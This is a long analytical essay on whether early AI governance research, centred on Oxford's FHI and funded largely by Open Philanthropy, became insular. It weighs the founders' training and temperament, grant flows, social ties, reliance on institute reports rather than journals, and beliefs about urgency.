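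A team that knows it is weak will take risks, and if all the teams are weak, the winner will be one that took them. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions if it sees that the second team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information can be dangerous. They suggest building trust between teams, merging projects and steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage.

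The method is attractive because all this follows from the assumptions, without any knowledge of a real race. But the model contains no government, inspector or court. The teams cannot sign an agreement and then cheat on it, so there is nothing to verify. The teams are all alike, so it makes no difference whether a rival is a company that a regulator could fine or a foreign military laboratory. The public, which would suffer from a disaster, has no influence on anyone's choice. The advice includes mergers, but the model cannot show who would control the merged project or why a government would allow it.

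Arms control specialists could have helped most with the result about information. In the model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas inspectors often want to know whether the other side is keeping a promise. Openness about safety precautions might make a race less dangerous even if openness about capability makes it more dangerous, but the model does not settle this. Armstrong and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote, warning that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach.

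A simple model has to leave things out, and "Racing to the Precipice" acknowledges that its model could be more realistic. The refinements it lists include uncertain information, unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time, but not institutions. A reader on the discussion forum LessWrong later asked Armstrong what he thought of adding a government regulator.

The 2013 version has only seven references. All are about AI or hazardous information, and four have authors from FHI or MIRI. None covers arms control or the patent races that economists had been modelling since at least the 1970s. A mathematician and two philosophers wrote the paper, and they used economists' methods without drawing on this economics literature. An economist would probably have known the work on patent races, and an economist refereeing the paper would probably have asked for it, so training in economics is a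 poor explanation for this gap.

### The same race, by a political scientist

Dafoe agrees, in his 2022 opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, that competitors may cut corners on safety. He treats this as one case of a wider problem, that competition can wear away anything people value that also slows them down, such as privacy or equality.

He then asks why competitors might fail to agree on limits. His reasons include uncertainty, rapid technical change, unequal interests, the difficulty of bargaining and rivalry between great powers. Here he cites political scientists on arms control and on why states fight wars that a bargain could have prevented. He also compares AI with earlier technologies that had many uses, such as printing, steam engines and electricity. Some of these had peaceful and military uses that were hard to separate, which makes arms control especially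 difficult. The 2013 model shows that agreement is desirable, and this chapter also explains why it is rare.

Training could explain the difference, but so could the purpose and date of the two works. The chapter is an overview, which is supposed to cite widely, whereas Armstrong and colleagues set out to present a model in eight pages. The chapter also came nine years later, when there was much more to cite.

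Dafoe also argues directly for a broad field, open to people with different motives. He writes that the missing pieces of a problem may lie "scattered throughout many disciplinary domains and policy areas", and he thinks it unhelpful to set AI ethics against research on existential risk, because much of the necessary work overlaps. This makes it hard to claim that the leader of the Oxford programme wanted an insular field. It is weaker evidence that the field was open, since people seldom urge their colleagues to do what they already do. The chapter also came out just after the period the critics complain about.

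### Training or temperament?

Temperament may explain both the founders' choice of degree and their narrow reading, in which case their training did not cause the narrowness. Someone who likes to work problems out from basic assumptions may choose philosophy or mathematics for that reason, and would have skipped the literature review whatever they studied. Fourcade and colleagues point out that different kinds of people choose different social sciences, although they mean differences in social background more than in style of thought.

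A shared temperament explains the founders' habit of reasoning from first principles more easily than training does. Yudkowsky is the clearest case. He had no degree, so no university can have taught him to reason this way, but he did so as much as anyone in the group. Bostrom had studied several subjects and was hardly confined to one department's reading list. Armstrong and Sandberg came from different sciences and still worked comfortably in the same style. The founders could also have picked up the style from one another once they had met.

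The group may have selected for temperament too. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015) records Bostrom's suggestion that backing capable people might work better than picking promising projects. He preferred that newcomers know the existing literature on AI safety rather than have AI researchers relabel their old work. These notes are only indirect evidence about governance, because he was discussing technical safety and also recommended several topics from mainstream computer science. But a group that looks for capable people who already know its own literature can easily end up with people who think alike, whatever their degrees.

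The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the founders never learned which books existed, a good reading list would have helped a lot. If they disliked that kind of reading, they would not have read the list, and the group would have needed to hire people with other habits. Garfinkel and Leung look like a useful test, because both started in technical subjects and then moved into studying politics or technology. Leung's historical thesis shows that she was willing to read other people's research, but she may have chosen that doctorate because she already wanted to do that kind of reading.

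## Did one large funder and a shared social network close the field?

Training and temperament might explain what the founders read, but dozens of people joined them later, and someone had to find and pay them. Critics suspect that money and friendship kept the newcomers much like the founders. This could have happened in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others. A funder might have picked people who already agreed with it, or applicants might have kept their doubts to themselves. Newcomers might all have arrived through the same career advisers and forums, and so read the same things. Funders and researchers might have been friends who seldom looked beyond their own circle.

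### Where the grants went

The best record of the funding is Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), in which the grant-maker Luke Muehlhauser listed 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance. Open Philanthropy cared most about "transformative AI", which he defined as software that affects the world at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did.

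Muehlhauser guessed that 22 of the 37 grants were almost entirely for governance. Fourteen of those went to people and institutions in American security and foreign policy, such as the RAND Corporation, the Wilson Center and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Only three went to Dafoe or his Oxford programme.

The other 15 grants supported recipients' wider work, including governance. Twelve of these went to organisations in or close to effective altruism: FHI, AI Impacts (a research project), the Future of Life Institute (which works on global catastrophic risks) and 80,000 Hours (which gives career advice).

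A count of grants doesn't show their size, and the list gives no dollar amounts. Open Philanthropy published the amounts separately, for example in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. The table shows the three biggest recipients and one smaller grant.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Share for AI governance |
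|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55.0 million | Over 90% |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30.0 million | 35–90% |
| FHI, several programmes | July 2018 | $12.3 million | Under 35% |
| FHI, general support | March 2017 | $2.0 million | Under 35% |
| Shared office in Oxford | February 2020 | $0.8 million | Under 35% |
| GovAI, then part of FHI | 2020 | $0.45 million | Over 90% |

These six grants total about $100 million. CSET received 55% of that, OpenAI 30%, and FHI with GovAI 15%. Including the other 31 grants would lower these percentages, but probably not by much. Even if those grants averaged $1 million each, the three recipients would still have received about three-quarters of the total.

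For governance work alone, however, CSET received at least $49.5 million from the grants in the table, and FHI and GovAI at most $5.4 million. So if Open Philanthropy's money determined what governance researchers read, the effect should have been strongest in Washington, but the critics mostly complain about Oxford.

The field had other funders, though their money is harder to trace. In November 2019, the Hewlett Foundation gave Georgetown University $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, about 4% of what Open Philanthropy had paid to launch the centre. Open Philanthropy added $46.9 million in 2021, so it is fair to call it CSET's dominant funder.

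Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists eight grants to FHI totaling $20.4 million, but calculating the funder's share of FHI's income would also require the institute's total income, including money from Oxford. Cremer and Kemp complain that a handful of wealthy donors steer an entire field, but they give no figure.

### Choosing people who agree

Formally, Open Philanthropy did not require grantees to share its views. Muehlhauser wrote that it would fund work with a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI, even if the grantee had no interest in the subject. He also listed work he had found helpful, regardless of who had funded it, including studies of military accidents and semiconductor supply chains.

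He described a different standard for newcomers, among whom the funder wanted to find "highly capable individuals with a passion for" making transformative AI turn out well. An expert on treaty verification might lack that passion and still know more about verification than anyone who had it. She could get a grant for a report, but a scholarship programme that selects for this passion would probably pass her over.

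The funder also had a reason to prefer like-minded people even for ordinary grants, because it often could not tell whether a policy would do good or harm. Tighter regulation might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might push AI development into countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this sign uncertainty. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm reduces the expected benefit to 20 units and raises the cost to $50,000 per unit.

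By this reasoning, a grantee who can be trusted to avoid harm is very valuable, and people usually find it easier to trust those who share their worries. Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET is an example. The funder feared that the new centre might draw attention to AI and lead to regulation too early, but was reassured because it believed CSET was just as cautious. It also thought that the director, Jason Matheny, broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, and it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

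The funder did select for shared aims, and this is the best documented of the four mechanisms because the funder described it openly. But people who share aims don't necessarily read the same work. Matheny, who had run the American intelligence community's research agency, hired people with backgrounds quite unlike those at FHI.

### Fear of offending funders

Most of the testimony about self-censorship comes from the reception of *Democratising Risk*. When the paper came out, Cremer and Kemp published an account of how colleagues had treated the drafts. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published text was version 28. They had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

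They reported that senior scholars warned them in private that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures would be unable to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some readers told them that the techno-utopian approach they criticised did not exist, or did not dominate, and then tried to stop them from publishing. They also wrote that many effective altruists judged the arguments on their merits and improved them. In their experience, the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with the movement, but this is only an impression, since there were about 20 reviewers and no published scores.

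All of this is testimony about private conversations. The senior scholars are anonymous, so an outsider can't tell how many there were or exactly what they said. Cremer and Kemp did not claim that any funder had punished them, and they did not know whether the warnings were justified.

Several funders replied in the comments on the post. William MacAskill, who had only had time to skim the paper, said he was sorry that people had discouraged the authors, and he offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism. Another grant-maker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. One commenter wrote that the people who predicted funders would be angry had not spoken for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker in the movement, said it was interested in paying for critiques.

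These replies are somewhat credible, since the people who made them would look bad if they broke their word. But they came after publication, and they don't contradict the testimony, which was about what researchers feared. A researcher who depends on one funder may keep quiet even if that funder would never retaliate, because she can't check that beforehand and may have nowhere else to apply.

Other readers thought the paper deserved its poor reception. One complained that it covered too much, asserted points it should have argued and ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a say in democratic decisions. The same reader asked whether anyone had actually threatened to withdraw money and whether the criticised authors had retaliated. This reader also argued that funders have a duty to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments, a claim that alarmed several others in the discussion.

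They then argued about whether a funder may insist on agreement at all. One commenter asked why an animal rights charity should not prefer applicants who care about animals. The best answer was that such a condition tends to spread. Staff who keep judging by impression whether a researcher still shares the charity's basic assumption may end up also rewarding those who share its particular conclusions. Reasonable grant-making could plausibly close a field this way, though nobody in the exchange showed that this had happened with any funder.

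Fear also explains some of the group's omissions better than others. It may explain why so few insiders attacked Bostrom's framework in print. A cautious researcher might also have avoided disaster research and STS, because both gave reasons to doubt that framework. But fear can hardly explain why someone would write about a race between AI teams without citing work on arms control, since no funder would have objected to the citation.

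### The same advisers and forums

Career advice could narrow what people read even if nobody was afraid. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) opens with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and chooses a career that fits what she has read. She gets a job building language models at a technology company and spends her spare time on safety papers from the same forums.

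Ahmed and colleagues asked how the AI safety community forms and keeps itself going. They treated it as an epistemic community and described its practices at four sites:

- career advising and web forums;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- research on AI safety;
- prize competitions.

They concluded that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one community. In their account, the community's recruitment and research support each other, and its moral convictions are closely tied to its claims to knowledge. Its members have taken its ideas well beyond the community by moving into companies, universities and policy organisations.

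The four practices could reinforce one another. For example, an adviser might send a student to a forum, where a forecast persuades her that time is short. A prize might then reward her for working on a problem that the forum's members already consider important. She could do all this without opening a journal on disaster research, even if nobody discouraged her from reading one.

The study describes one community qualitatively, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine others in depth, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than comparable fields. The contrast might be smaller than it looks. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), by the editors of the same special issue, argues that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

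Ahmed presented the research at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy while it was still in progress. She had previously worked at the AI Now Institute, so she was a scholar from the AI ethics side writing about its rival. Her background is a reason to want a second study, but not to dismiss hers.

Ahmed and colleagues' account also fits early AI governance imperfectly, because it covers AI safety as a whole and was written after the boom of 2022, when FTX's charitable fund spent heavily on these communities. That fund collapsed with the exchange in less than a year, and the community carried on. This suggests that its social ties could survive the loss of a major donor, although Open Philanthropy was still funding much of its work.

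Most of the evidence on governance before 2022 comes from grants. Open Philanthropy supported 80,000 Hours in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and Muehlhauser praised its career guides, podcast and job listings on AI governance. In 2020 Open Philanthropy also funded training at FHI, giving $939,263 for doctoral places (Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*) and, by its own account, $1.6 million for a programme for early-career scholars.

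These grants show that a shared route into the field existed, but not how many governance researchers took it or what they read on the way. The young disaster specialist whom other effective altruists urged to move to AI alignment is the kind of case one would expect, but a survey of how people entered the field would be much stronger evidence than one story.

### Friends, housemates and colleagues

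Some funders and grantees were close. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy described its $30 million grant as the start of a partnership, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

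This is strong evidence of a conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for publishing it. It is weaker evidence about governance research, because OpenAI was mainly building AI systems.

The Oxford office in the table is more relevant here. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations*, a copy of the funder's record, the money helped to house FHI with the Centre for Effective Altruism and two related research groups. People who share an office swap drafts and recommend books to each other, and these four organisations already had a lot in common. FHI's researchers would have had different conversations if they had shared an office with Oxford's international lawyers.

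Careers overlapped too. Helen Toner advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, became an affiliate of Dafoe's Oxford centre, and then helped to found CSET with Open Philanthropy's money. While affiliated with the Oxford centre, she lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI. A critic could cite her career as proof of a small world, but her connections also gave her a way to learn things that few others in the network knew.

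Friendships within the network are well documented, but their effect on what people read is mostly guesswork. The co-author lists and acknowledgements in the Oxford group's papers might show whether anyone outside the network read drafts.

### Money for outsiders

CSET is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy did not close the field, because few of its founding staff could have picked up their reading habits from effective altruist forums. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on arms control at the Pentagon. William Hannas, a former professor of Chinese, had analysed China's science and technology for the CIA. Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the American military's highest court of appeal.

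Matheny was an insider who also had excellent government credentials. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, cites a 2006 paper by Matheny alongside Bostrom's work as an example of the hope that humanity will settle space. After the funder found him, Matheny recruited outsiders.

Open Philanthropy gave its largest governance grant to CSET. If CSET's staff count as part of the governance group, the grant made the group much less insular. If they don't, Open Philanthropy gave that grant to outsiders, so it probably didn't fund only its friends, but the Oxford group may have stayed as insular as it was.

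Open Philanthropy also took its model of success from arms control. Muehlhauser described how, at the end of the Soviet Union, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the fate of about 27,000 nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, later Secretary of Defense, presented its report to the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Their law paid for former Soviet states to secure and dismantle weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated 7,616 warheads. Muehlhauser said he did not think AI was like loose nuclear weapons, but he admired how a modest grant to the right experts had led to a very effective law.

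The openness had limits, since none of the 37 recipients on the list is a centre for disaster research, futures studies or STS. These gaps largely match those in the group's own reading. Perhaps the funding shaped what researchers read, or perhaps the funder asked the researchers which outsiders were useful and they named the fields they already read.

### Which came first?

The group's way of reasoning is older than the grants. Gleiberman traces much of the agenda to the transhumanists of the late 1990s and early 2000s, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Her main example is Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". He calculated that settling our part of the universe one second sooner could add more than 10²⁹ human lives. But a catastrophe before then might prevent all of those lives, so someone who wants as many good lives as possible should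 care about safety far more than speed.

The argument depends on a few assumptions about value and some rough physics, and it does not draw on research about how societies handle disasters. Bostrom published it two years before he founded FHI and twelve years before Open Philanthropy's first AI grants.

Gleiberman goes much further, arguing that effective altruism is a Trojan horse for transhumanism and that its leaders adopted the language of safety to make their aims respectable. She has one good piece of evidence for a deliberate strategy, a 2002 document in which the transhumanist James Hughes urged his allies to drop their hostility to government and promise safe, fairly distributed technology.

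But Hughes was one activist, and people can sincerely fear a technology they also hope for. Gleiberman's text is a draft chapter in a working paper series, and it reads more as an accusation than as a test of rival explanations. Her dates are useful even to someone who rejects her account of the motives. She also blames the financial interests of technology billionaires, but if the ideas had formed by the early 2000s, those interests can better explain why the ideas spread than why people first held them.

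The early work on AI also came before the large grants. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote their model of an AI race, which has seven references, in 2013. MIRI had been working for over a decade when it received $3.75 million through Open Philanthropy in October 2017, a grant recorded in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. Grants made in 2015 or later cannot have caused habits already visible in 2013.

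The Oxford governance programme is harder to judge because it started when Open Philanthropy's money arrived. Open Philanthropy says its 2017 grant to FHI paid for part of the programme, and it also funded Dafoe at Yale that year. The programme's researchers may have inherited FHI's habits, but they never worked there without Open Philanthropy's support, so the timing doesn't distinguish FHI's influence from the funder's.

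The funder's support for outsiders cannot have had much effect on the early years either. Ten of the 14 grants to security and foreign policy specialists date from 2020. By then the Oxford group had written its research agenda and the report on malicious uses of AI.

On balance, Open Philanthropy's money did more to preserve the field's insularity than to create it. The money helped a group with settled habits grow, and paid for much of the advice and training through which newcomers could learn those habits. Open Philanthropy also brought in security specialists on a large scale, so it could widen the field when it saw a reason to. The strongest criticism of it is that it apparently saw no reason to bring in disaster researchers, who would have cost much less than $55 million.

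## Did publishing on forums and in institute reports cut it off?

Open Philanthropy's money also made researchers less dependent on journals. Most academics need journal articles to get a job or a promotion, but someone with a grant or a post at an institute could just put a paper on a website. Critics think this removed peer review, in which an outsider would have read the draft and asked about the missing literature.

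### How a journal can force contact

In peer review, other specialists judge a piece of research, usually before publication. An author first chooses a journal, and with it a discipline. The editor asks two or more specialists to referee the paper, normally without telling the author who they are. The referees can recommend rejection or changes, and the editor can refuse to publish until the author has dealt with their objections.

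A researcher who proposes that governments inspect each other's data centres might send the paper to an arms control journal. A referee who has spent years on weapons inspections might ask why it never mentions how host countries obstructed inspectors in the past. The researcher would then have to read the research on those cases or try another journal. Once published, the paper would appear in the databases scholars search, so inspection specialists who have never heard of effective altruism might find it. They would also have a reason to answer it, since a reply in a journal helps their careers.

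Peer review often fails to do this. Editors commonly look for referees in a paper's bibliography, so a paper that cites only the author's friends may be reviewed by one of them. Some referees mainly ask for citations to their own work. A philosophy journal would probably send the inspection paper to philosophers, who would miss the gap too.

Some evidence suggests that review makes research more accurate. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016) mentions an admittedly contrived experiment in which accuracy rose from 39% to 78% after reviewers had looked at the solutions. But this doesn't show that reviewers would also notice when a whole discipline is missing.

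Authors who use an institute or a forum skip most of these steps and gain speed:

| | Journal article | Institute report | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the draft | Referees whom the editor picks | Colleagues and people the author invites | Friends, or nobody |
| Who can block it | The editor | The institute | At most a moderator |
| How outsiders find it | Databases, citations, the journal's own readers | The institute's website, the press, some databases | Links and web searches |
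| Usual delay | Months or years | Weeks or months | Almost none |
| How readers object | A later article or letter | Wherever they can | Public comments, often the same day |

In *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, Waschke-Wischedag (2023) told effective altruists that publishing only on a few websites excluded most researchers from ever noticing their work. This claim is too strong for institute reports, because Google Scholar lists many of them, but closer to the truth for forum posts.

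Anyone can see the objections to a forum post, whereas referees' reports usually stay private. Open comments can also bring in outsiders whom a journal would miss. The medical journal *Pediatrics* began publishing online responses in 1998 and called them "post-publication peer review". One was a statistical correction from a grocery store clerk, whom no editor would have picked as a referee. Yet the man who launched the scheme concluded in *The problems with calling comments post publication peer review* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2012) that the journal had only had online letters. The important difference from peer review is that nobody has to invite the right specialist to comment, and the author doesn't have to answer her if she does.

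Some forums are also less open to strangers than journals, which at least let anyone submit a paper. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving mainly funds, describes the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. To become members, authors need "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

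### Where the early work appeared

*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), the best survey of the AI governance literature, covers peer-reviewed articles, books, reports and web forums, but sorts them by topic rather than by outlet. Counting its references by outlet would probably make the group look more academic than it was, because the survey also includes outsiders' research on other technologies if it offered lessons for AI.

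Maas wrote in 2023 that a significant part of the key work in the field was unpublished, and he estimated that his review captured at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions. The rest includes papers he missed as well as unreleased drafts. An unpublished draft is much more closed than a forum post, because outsiders can't find it, cite it or correct it. The share of unpublished work may have been different before 2021.

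The better-known early works give a rough idea of where researchers published:

| Work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, 2013 | FHI report, then the journal *AI & Society* in 2016 |
| Grace's historical case studies, 2015 | MIRI reports |
| Brundage on responsible innovation, 2016 | Chapter in an academic book |
| Liu, Lauta and Maas on vulnerability, 2018 | The journal *Futures* |
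| Avin and colleagues on classifying catastrophes, 2018 | The journal *Futures* |
| Report on malicious uses of AI, 2018 | Joint report by several institutes |
| Ding's study of China's AI capabilities, 2018 | FHI report |
| Dafoe's research agenda, 2018 | FHI report |
| Leung's historical comparison, 2019 | Doctoral thesis |
| The windfall clause, 2020 | FHI report and conference paper |
| Belfield on activism, 2020 | Conference paper |
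| Zaidi and Dafoe on the Baruch Plan, 2021 | Report by the Oxford governance centre |

Five of these twelve works came out only as institute reports. Six appeared in a journal, an academic book or conference proceedings, two of them after or alongside a report. The twelfth is a thesis, which examiners had to approve. None is a forum post, though people still discuss these works, and less successful ones may have been published differently. Forums mattered more in technical AI safety and, as Ahmed and colleagues found, as a place where newcomers learned what to think about. For governance research, the charge has to be mainly about institute reports.

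### Why researchers avoided journals

The most quoted explanation comes from David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, recalled urging AI safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine-learning venues. They gave him three reasons for not doing so:

1. Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
2. They did not know how to write machine-learning papers.
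3. They were too busy with other things, and nobody wanted to do it.

Transformer presents these as the reasons such researchers tend to give. Krueger himself claimed less, calling his post a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations.

All three reasons come from technical safety, and they fit governance unevenly. The second hardly fits, since Dafoe and FHI's early staff had already written for journals. The third could apply to anyone. The first is almost a definition of insularity, but governance researchers could not have believed it for long, because they also needed to reach officials. Officials are more likely to read a free report with a summary than a journal article, which gave governance researchers, unlike technical researchers, a good reason to prefer institute reports.

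Krueger also offered what he called a cynical explanation. Researchers who don't publish build a moat around their work, because anyone who wants to join in has to talk to them and no better-qualified rival can make the work obsolete. He added that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives. A commenter replied that anybody can read a forum for free, so the moat is really around the journals. That is a good answer for forum posts, but not for the unpublished drafts Maas mentions.

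Another commenter, who wrote for both forums and journals, thought people too easily believed they were making progress when referees would have shown that their work duplicated research they had never heard of. Speed also mattered. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. That is a long time for someone testing the latest model, but a history of the Baruch Plan will not go out of date during peer review.

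Some researchers also worried about information hazards, Bostrom's 2011 term for the risks of spreading true information. A technical researcher might hold back a safety idea that would also make AI systems more capable. In governance, a paper on how to cheat inspectors might help people cheat, and one on AI's military value might attract generals' attention. But this worry can't explain why anyone would choose a forum over a journal, because a free web page spreads information faster and further than a paywalled article. It is a much better explanation for keeping drafts private, though it is hard to check, since outsiders can't tell whether an author withheld a draft because it was dangerous or because it was weak.

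### Would referees have helped?

The best-known critic of publication practice in effective altruism is David Thorstad, a philosopher who started a blog about his doubts while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thorstad (2022), in *New blog*, said he liked many things about the movement. In *Epistemics part 1 introduction*, he objects that effective altruists often publish without independent vetting, on blogs, forums and podcasts or through foundations that issue their own reports. Even when a foundation commissions reviews, he writes, the reviewers often have few publications, lack advanced degrees and share the movement's outlook, and they cannot reject or change the work.

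Thorstad's complaint combines two problems, who the reviewers are and what power they have. A foundation could solve the first by paying a retired weapons inspector to comment on a report about inspections. She would probably notice the missing literature even if she couldn't block publication, but she couldn't make the author read it. The second problem is harder, because an institute that lets outsiders veto its reports gives up much of the speed and freedom that made reports attractive.

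Some defenders answered, with some grounds, that referees would have dismissed the subject without considering the argument. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment research as "very fringe". If referees reject a paper because its topic sounds like science fiction, the author learns nothing about arms control.

The defence is weaker for governance than for technical safety, because half of the twelve works in the table appeared in reviewed outlets. *Futures* and *AI & Society* both published work on catastrophic risk and advanced AI. However, the table doesn't show how many papers journals rejected, or how many the authors never submitted because they expected a rejection.

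Other defenders criticize the journals. Trueblood et al. (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, complain that commercial publishers profit from unpaid reviewers, keep readers out with paywalls and charge high fees for open access. Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors* adds that universal review before publication is fairly recent and historically strange. These are good reasons to try other systems, but they don't show that those systems put authors in touch with outsiders, and a forum may do the opposite. In a comment on *Online discussion is better than pre publication peer review*, one of LessWrong's most prominent members admitted that getting no response to a post was very discouraging. If replies are the reward for writing, people will tend to write what the forum's regulars want to discuss.

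### A code in place of referees

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes eight principles meant to supply some of the discipline that forums and reports lack. Researchers would have to, for example, share their data and code, report failures as well as successes, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim. Navaie wants journals, funders and laboratories to enforce the principles, so they would add to peer review where it exists and replace it only where it doesn't.

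The code would also require the lead researcher to convince a committee, including an independent safety reviewer and an outside specialist, before withholding dangerous information. The committee would publish its members' names, disclose that it had withheld something, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Outsiders could appeal to a second committee. Readers could then at least tell whether a draft had been withheld because it was dangerous or had simply been abandoned.

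Nobody has yet tried the code on research in progress. Navaie tested only whether people could score papers against it. One person scored eight published technical papers, and a second person also scored three of them. According to the write-up, independent verification was near zero in every group of papers, but its own scores average about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. In a separate pilot, one person reviewed ten papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. A trial with a journal, funder or laboratory is the last of four planned stages, and Navaie describes the code as "not a validated intervention".

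The scoring system would probably do little to make governance research less insular. Most of its principles suit experiments, whereas a study of the Baruch Plan has no code to release and nothing to replicate. The list of principles includes "cross disciplinary audits", but the scoring rules leave them out, so a paper could get full marks even if another AI safety group had carried out all the independent checks.

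### Format or audience?

Economists and machine-learning researchers also circulate a lot of unreviewed work. Economists may discuss a working paper for years before a journal publishes it. According to Transformer, even traditional machine-learning researchers have largely abandoned journals for preprint servers, where they post papers before review. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference.

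But authors in both fields usually expect to face referees later, and they write with that in mind. Their readers also include thousands of specialists with different opinions, some of them rivals eager to find mistakes. An institute report that circulates mainly among the author's friends is as unreviewed as an economics working paper, but it faces much less criticism.

Peer review does not guarantee openness. Economists had demanding journals even when they cited mostly one another. Referees make authors read what the referees have read, which is usually work from their own discipline. The early governance researchers could have founded a journal, refereed each other's papers, and stayed just as insular.

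The group's own papers also suggest that the audience mattered more than the format. Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan, one of the group's most outward-looking works, was published as an institute report. As a historian of technology, Zaidi already knew much of what a referee from that field would have asked for. The race model cited nothing on arms control or patent races in 2013, yet a journal published it three years later. Comparing the reference lists of the 2013 and journal versions would show whether the referees had asked for anything more.

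Some researchers did write for security scholars. In 2019 Maas published a paper in *Contemporary Security Policy* on lessons from nuclear arms control for limiting military AI. That year, Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* about how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. These papers show that the group could reach a relevant established field when it tried. They aren't evidence that publishing there taught the researchers anything, because Maas had presumably read about arms control before choosing that audience.

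Publishing on forums and in institute reports probably limited the group's readership more than it limited what its members read. A commenter on *Publish or perish* had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author, and others could not tell what the article meant. Institute reports look more like scholarship and probably fared better, but an arms control specialist had no professional reason to respond to one. The group therefore received fewer corrections from outside than it would have in journals, even if nothing stopped its members from reading other people's work.

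Another commenter, who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper, was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent that time on journal articles. He read their papers closely and contacted them, and one told him he might be the first person to have read a paper in detail besides the referees and the author's own circle. A third commenter answered that hardly anyone in the community was so active. If that is right, most researchers needed a push to contact outsiders, and publishing on a forum or in an institute report did not provide one.

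## Did urgency and the search for neglected problems discourage literature review?

Researchers who had no professional reason to contact outsiders could still have read their books. Critics suspect that two common beliefs discouraged this. Researchers who believed time was short may have been reluctant to spend two months in a library, and those who believed hardly anyone had studied their problems before may have expected to find nothing there. A person can hold either belief without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

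### Deadlines decades away

Bostrom called the last chapter of *Superintelligence* "Crunch time" and its opening section "Philosophy with a deadline". He described a discovery as an act that makes information available sooner, so solving a problem usually achieves little if someone else would soon have solved it, however brilliant the solution. He wanted researchers to choose time-sensitive problems over timeless ones, which more capable people or machines could solve later. Katja Grace summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 29* (2015), her notes for an online reading group.

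Taken seriously, this argument supports reviewing the literature. A researcher who rediscovers a published finding makes it available sooner only to readers who would never have looked in the existing literature.

Bostrom also wanted researchers to look for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show a whole plan to be misguided. He expected this search to cross disciplines, but added that it had no established method and required difficult original thinking. A reader could easily take that as permission to think first and read later, and the excuse would be the newness of the subject more than a lack of time.

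The careers group 80,000 Hours used more urgent language. It introduced a 2017 interview, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, as being about people "racing" to make the world safe for advanced AI. However, most of the dates people in the network gave were decades away. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief Open Philanthropy investigation from about 2015, said the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades off. Open Philanthropy also worried that early work might prove redundant, because other people would do the important work once the danger was closer.

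Holden Karnofsky, in a 2016 post with the same main title, argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years made the subject urgent. Philanthropists often wait a long time for results, especially when they help new fields and institutions grow, so 20 years is not long for them. He also thought transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than a century away.

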